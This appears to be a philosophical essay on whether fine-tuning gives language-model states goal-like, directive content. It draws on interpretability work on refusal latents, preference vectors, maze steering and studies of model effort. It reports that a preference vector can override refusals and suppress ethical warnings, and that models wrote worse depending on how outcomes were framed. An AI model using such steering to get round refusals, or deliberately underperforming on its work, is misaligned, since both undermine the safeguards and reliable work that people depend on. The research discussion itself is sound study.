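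A directive state has to be active before its condition holds. Suppose the toy model also has a feature for civil conversation, with strength 3 after friendly messages and 0 after insults. The feature makes polite words more likely. Fine-tuning then sets it to 3 at the start of every reply, even when the user has been rude. The feature is now often wrong as a description of the conversation so far, but it makes the reply polite, and training set it to 3 because polite replies were rewarded. By Shea's definition, it would now be directive, with content something like "make this civil".

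### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, gives systems goals. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained by supervised learning, guessed one of 1,000 categories for each image and then received the correct label. Its guesses did not affect which image came next. A system that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning receives only the change in its score as feedback, and each action affects what appears on the screen next. To do well, it has to choose actions partly for what they make possible later, which Butlin calls their instrumental value.

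In Q-learning, a common method, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose one action pays 1 point and leads nowhere, while another pays nothing but leads to a place where the next action pays 10. Once the system has learned the value of that last action, the correction for the unpaid one is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, with γ at 0.9. Its estimate rises towards 9, and the system comes to prefer it to the action that pays 1.

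On Butlin's account, a supervised system that copied every move of a reinforcement learning agent would still have no goals, because its own training never responded to the consequences of its moves. The agent, however, would keep its goals even after developers froze its weights. Base models have no goals on this account, because a model's predictions during pretraining never change the text it receives next, although they do when people later use the model to generate text.

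Supervised fine-tuning is no different in this respect. DPO, which is newer than Butlin's work, seems to belong in the same category because it trains on fixed pairs of answers. But it has the same ideal solution as reward training with a KL penalty. So if Butlin is right, two models could match in the probability they give each answer but differ in whether they have goals.

Reinforcement learning on written answers is harder to classify than the maze, where every move changes the model's position. If each token counts as an output, each output changes the next input, and the reward at the end affects them all. This resembles Monte Carlo control, which credits each action with all the reward that follows it, and which Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. If the whole answer counts as a single output, the task is more like choosing between slot machines, because the answer has no effect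 on the next prompt. Butlin says that systems for such problems are generally not agents.

Butlin also distinguishes the goals of a whole system from the functions of its parts. AlexNet's internal features have functions because training kept them for their effects, but the network as a whole has no goals. Similarly, a fine-tuned model could contain a directive representation without being an agent.

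Preference tuning is central to *The Vector Grounding Problem* by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), which asks how the states of a system that has only processed text can refer to anything outside it. Someone who knew no Chinese would seem to face the same problem with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models escape the problem, particularly those fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they have the right causal and historical relations to the world. If so, preference tuning can give internal states functions that concern the world. But those functions might be descriptive rather than directive, for example if people reward answers that match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also leave open whether the models have any mental properties.

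### Toxicity, refusal and success

DPO made models less toxic through small shifts in many neurons. Because training favored less toxic text, the toxicity direction has not gained the function of producing toxic text. The shift away from toxicity is a more plausible candidate for a directive representation. However, Shea's definition applies only to states that correlate with the condition they are supposed to produce, and in GPT-2 the shift was a fairly constant offset. A state that is the same on every prompt carries no information, so it can make text less toxic without representing that outcome.

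The trained models also complete different hostile prompts with different harmless words, but this is weak evidence that they reach one outcome by several means. The rest of the network supplies those words, as it did before fine-tuning, and the offset only makes toxic ones less likely. It would be better evidence if a model apologised after researchers forced an insult into its reply.

Refusal is a stronger case. Gemma's latent for harmful instructions makes refusal more likely. Refusing is the right response only if the request is already harmful, so the latent describes the request. It may also direct the model to refuse, much as the hen's call both reports food and summons the chicks. The latent would then describe the request's harmfulness and direct a refusal, so it would not have changed from describing a condition to bringing about that same condition.

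The direction for declining favours imagined earlier could change in this way if chat training makes it active on a harmful request before the model has refused anything. If training kept it because it leads to refusals, it would be directive by Shea's definition. To meet Ward's condition, it would have to lead to refusal by different means. This is possible, because a refusal can take many forms, from a flat no to an offer of safer help. However, in Minder and colleagues' cheese-making test, the latent for harmful instructions made the model begin a refusal but did not make it keep to it.

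Refusals may also depend partly on a more general state, such as an unfavourable representation of the task. Gilg and colleagues report that the preference vector, which they used to control Gemma's choice between tasks, can also override refusals of harmful requests and suppress ethical warnings on long prompts.

Maze training makes the axis of success and failure respond to tiles. The axis might then represent "this move leads to a ruler", which is descriptive, or "go to the ruler", which is directive. The researchers measured it as the model gave its move, with the neighbouring tiles visible in the prompt, so both readings predict their results.

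*Do bots feel bad?* finds no evidence that the model assigns a separate value to each possible move and compares them, or that the axis helps the model revise its strategy during a game. A simpler possibility is that the axis represents the value of carrying on relative to trying something else, and the model switches when this value is low. That would fit the excessive backtracking that the Mold vector caused. The maze cannot test this idea, because a tile turns into Mold once the model has visited it, so retracing a path is never worthwhile.

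The steering results favour a descriptive interpretation, on which the axis registers how well things are going and other parts of the model respond. The Gold vector made models more confident and less inclined to backtrack. If the axis were a target, steering towards success should instead have made the models try harder to achieve it. Similarly, raising a heating system's temperature reading switches the heating off, whereas raising its target temperature makes it work harder. The descriptive interpretation also fits what happened when Li and colleagues removed the outcome direction, since a model that can't register how well things are going will respond less to an announcement.

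The preference vector is a better candidate for a directive state. Gilg and colleagues tested whether it tracks how the model evaluates a task or only what the task contains. They gave Gemma replies that fulfilled harmful or harmless requests and compared the vector's scores. Harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones with the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 higher with an evil persona. A probe on a text-embedding model scored the harmful replies lower in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01 respectively, so the conversation's content alone does not easily explain the reversal.

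However, the vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than the model's preferences. *Do bots feel bad?* also points out that removing the vector left the model's natural choices almost unchanged. So although adding the vector can control the model's choices, the vector is at most part of what normally produces them.

None of these experiments blocked the usual route to an outcome to see whether the state would lead the model round the obstacle. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in behaviour. They told the open model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched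 the key and reached the goal in every trial.

With the door removed, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model collected it 67.3% of the time and reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% when the grid had no key. The model can evidently reach the same outcome by different means, but it also tends to go for objects that usually help it reach a goal, even when they are useless. The prompt supplied its goal, and the experiment did not trace the model's flexibility in means to a state that fine-tuning had changed.

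### What was directive before fine-tuning

The base model's last layers already have the job of producing token probabilities, although the argument for yes treats the model's states as descriptive. For example, a late state might raise the score of "mat" after "The cat sat on the". This state is descriptive in that it correlates with "mat" being the next word in the text but doesn't cause it, because the text was already written. It is also directive, like a motor command for a fixed movement, in that it correlates with the model giving "mat" a high probability and helps the model by producing that result.

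Pretraining probably creates directive states, but they direct only the model's next output. Fine-tuning could extend this to a whole refusal or to a tile several moves away. Butlin's contrast matters most here, because pretraining never favours a word for its effect on what the model will read next.

A different objection is that fine-tuning may select only the consumer. In recruitment, the new connection exists because of its rewarded effects, but the old state exists because it helped to predict text, so the state's function may not have changed. This objection is weak against Millikan's theory, in which a representation's content depends on how its consumer uses it. It matters more for theories in which content depends on why the state itself exists.

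The experiments suggest that fine-tuning often changes both when a state is active and how the model uses it. Maze training made the welfare axis respond to tiles, and bad training data made the toxic persona more active in ordinary answers. By contrast, the correction of Laubrock's negated statements came mostly from a new readout. A new readout alone will usually leave a state descriptive. If the state is active only once its condition holds, a consumer can respond to that condition but cannot use the state as a target. The main exception is a state that already predicts what comes next, such as a refusal.

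### Describing an assistant character

Even a state that reliably leads to refusals might be descriptive. A base model can represent a character in a story as stubborn and predict stubborn words without being stubborn itself. Similarly, a fine-tuned model might represent that the assistant would refuse and produce the text the assistant would write, without having its own disposition to refuse.

Several findings fit this reading. Claude uses the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. In open-ended tests, Gilg and colleagues found that steering with the assistant's preference vector made an evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but did not make the ordinary assistant measurably more evil. They also found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the personas.

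A chat model that avoids discussing some subject may represent avoiding it as a goal for the assistant, or may just have a very strong expectation that the assistant will avoid it. Either state would produce the same text, unless the reply already contains something that conflicts with it. Researchers could create such a conflict by inserting the first steps of a forbidden recipe into the assistant's reply. A descriptive state should change, because someone who has begun to explain the recipe is probably not going to refuse. A directive state should persist and make the model break off. The test is imperfect because a descriptive state could also make the model break off, if the model expects the assistant to notice and correct its mistakes.

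Shea's definitions give a further reason to distinguish the readings. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, predictions can match an existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the answer itself and then receives a reward. Suppose a state represents the assistant as refusing, and the assistant refuses only because of that state. The state succeeds by making itself true, and Shea's definition of descriptive content excludes explanations of success of this kind. So a prediction that reward training keeps because it fulfils itself has become directive.

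The character reading is therefore more convincing for models trained on example answers than for models trained on rewards. The KL penalty weakens this contrast because it keeps the reward-trained model close to the starting model, whose probabilities came from matching text.

### Disputes about where functions come from

These arguments assume that training gives internal states their functions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) accepts a role for training but disputes what the resulting states represent. It argues that features in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs.

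On this account, a feature for polite replies might come to represent what annotators consider polite. That would change the feature's content, but not whether it is descriptive or directive. A model could have a state that directs it to write what annotators will approve of. This would matter a great deal in practice when the replies they approve of are not the polite ones. The account also seems to fit preference tuning better than training on a maze or with a mathematics checker, where the reward does not depend on an annotator's opinion of each output.

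*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, rejects functions based on history and instead proposes "deployment functions", which come from what people design or use a system to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it contributes to the system's purpose, even if nobody knows about that contribution. For example, Roman concrete survived in seawater because its minerals formed microscopic plate-like structures. Forming them was a function of the minerals, even though the Romans could not have conceived of such structures.

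This proposal suits researchers who want to know why a system succeeds or fails at its current task. It would also shift the question from training to use, because a base model used as an assistant with the URIAL prompt could have the same directive states as a fine-tuned assistant. The proposal handles unwanted behaviour less well. When a model becomes misaligned by accident, its toxic persona contributes to nothing that its designers or users intend, so the persona has no deployment function. But an account of directive states should cover such cases.

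In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Søgaard raises a related problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière. If a pretrained model already gave ideal answers, fine-tuning would leave its weights unchanged. Their view implies that the model's states could then refer to the world, while those of an identical copy that skipped fine-tuning could not. Søgaard finds this absurd, given how often people copy and back up models. Butlin accepts a similar result for agency, holding that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Someone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to prefer tests based on what a state does now.

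### Preferences that did not change effort

On any theory of what gives states their content, a desire should affect behaviour in more than one setting. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust internal representations and meet the main conditions philosophers have set for them, including selection by training. They are less sure that models have dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. The behaviour of models in games suggests that their outputs might be this stable, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

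Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it prefers. They first had seven models make many choices between outcomes, such as saving various numbers of people or animals or enacting different policies. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation project that would save 60 giant pandas. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the outcome was from the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

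A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. The table shows how often they preferred the first-named condition, leaving out ties. Chance is 50%.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
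| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred had no detectable effect on how well they wrote, even when the differences in preference were larger or the models could reason before writing essays. They had room to improve, since their writing easily beat the same baseline when they were urged to try harder. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, such as research on biological weapons.

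*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a shorter account of the same study, concludes that models should count as lacking desires until there is evidence otherwise. One reader suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change their work in the same set-up, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Another possible problem is that the example prompt told the model to focus solely on the essay topic, which an obedient model might take as an instruction to ignore the pandas. Harmful outcomes may have changed the models' work despite this instruction because developers train models specifically to avoid contributing to harm.

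Other studies do find links between stated preferences and behaviour. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports reliable correlations between the two in a virtual environment. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session, and correlated at 0.33 with its performance. But a model might rate a task highly because it expects to do it well, which would produce the same correlation even if the model had no desire to do the task. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

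The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nahum and colleagues found that promising a $1,000 reward made models more likely to choose a task, but encouraging prompts did not consistently improve their work. Telling models that the task was meaningless reduced their effort and performance. In both studies, incentives affected choices more reliably than they improved the work, while discouraging or harmful framings made the work worse.

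*AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end conversations they rate as bad when they have a tool for doing so, which is closer to acting on a preference. However, *Do bots feel bad?* notes that the relationship between ratings and ending conversations was much stronger in some models than in others. Also, a model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might end conversations about them and call them unpleasant without one state causing both. The experimenters did not test this by steering the models along the relevant direction.

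The effort experiment is evidence against ordinary desires, which combine with beliefs about how to satisfy them. A person who wanted to save pandas and believed that a good essay would save them would have a reason to write a better one. The experiment is weaker evidence against simpler directive states. The state behind a model's choice might lead directly to picking an option, as the bee's dance leads to a flight, without being available for any other task. Such a state could be directive by Shea's definition without affecting how well the model writes an essay.

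### An experiment to separate the readings

Researchers could modify the office-supply maze to test whether a state such as the success axis measures how the game is going, predicts what this player will do, or acts as a directive to reach a ruler. They would add locked doors and keys, identify the state in the base model, and follow it through reward training. They could then compare the effects of three interventions.

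| Intervention | Gauge | Prediction | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the state while the ruler is still far away | The model stops searching | The model heads for the ruler | The model heads for the ruler |
| Tell the model that this player nearly always fails | It keeps trying | It plays badly | It keeps trying |
| Lock a door on the usual route | The state weakens until the model finds the key | The state follows what such a player would probably do | The state stays strong and the model fetches the key |

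The information about the player should concern past results, not aims, because a prompt that changes the player's aims might also change what the model is trying to do. Researchers should also remove the state and check whether the model gets worse at getting around obstacles but can still describe another player's progress. Without this test, they can't rule out that the state is able to guide the model but normally doesn't, as seems to be the case with Gilg and colleagues' preference vector.

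Finally, researchers could train a second model by supervised learning to copy the first model's moves, then run the same tests on both. Most of the original maze effects persisted under supervised fine-tuning, so the two models might well behave alike. Butlin would still say that only the first has a goal. Tests of the finished models couldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how the models were trained.
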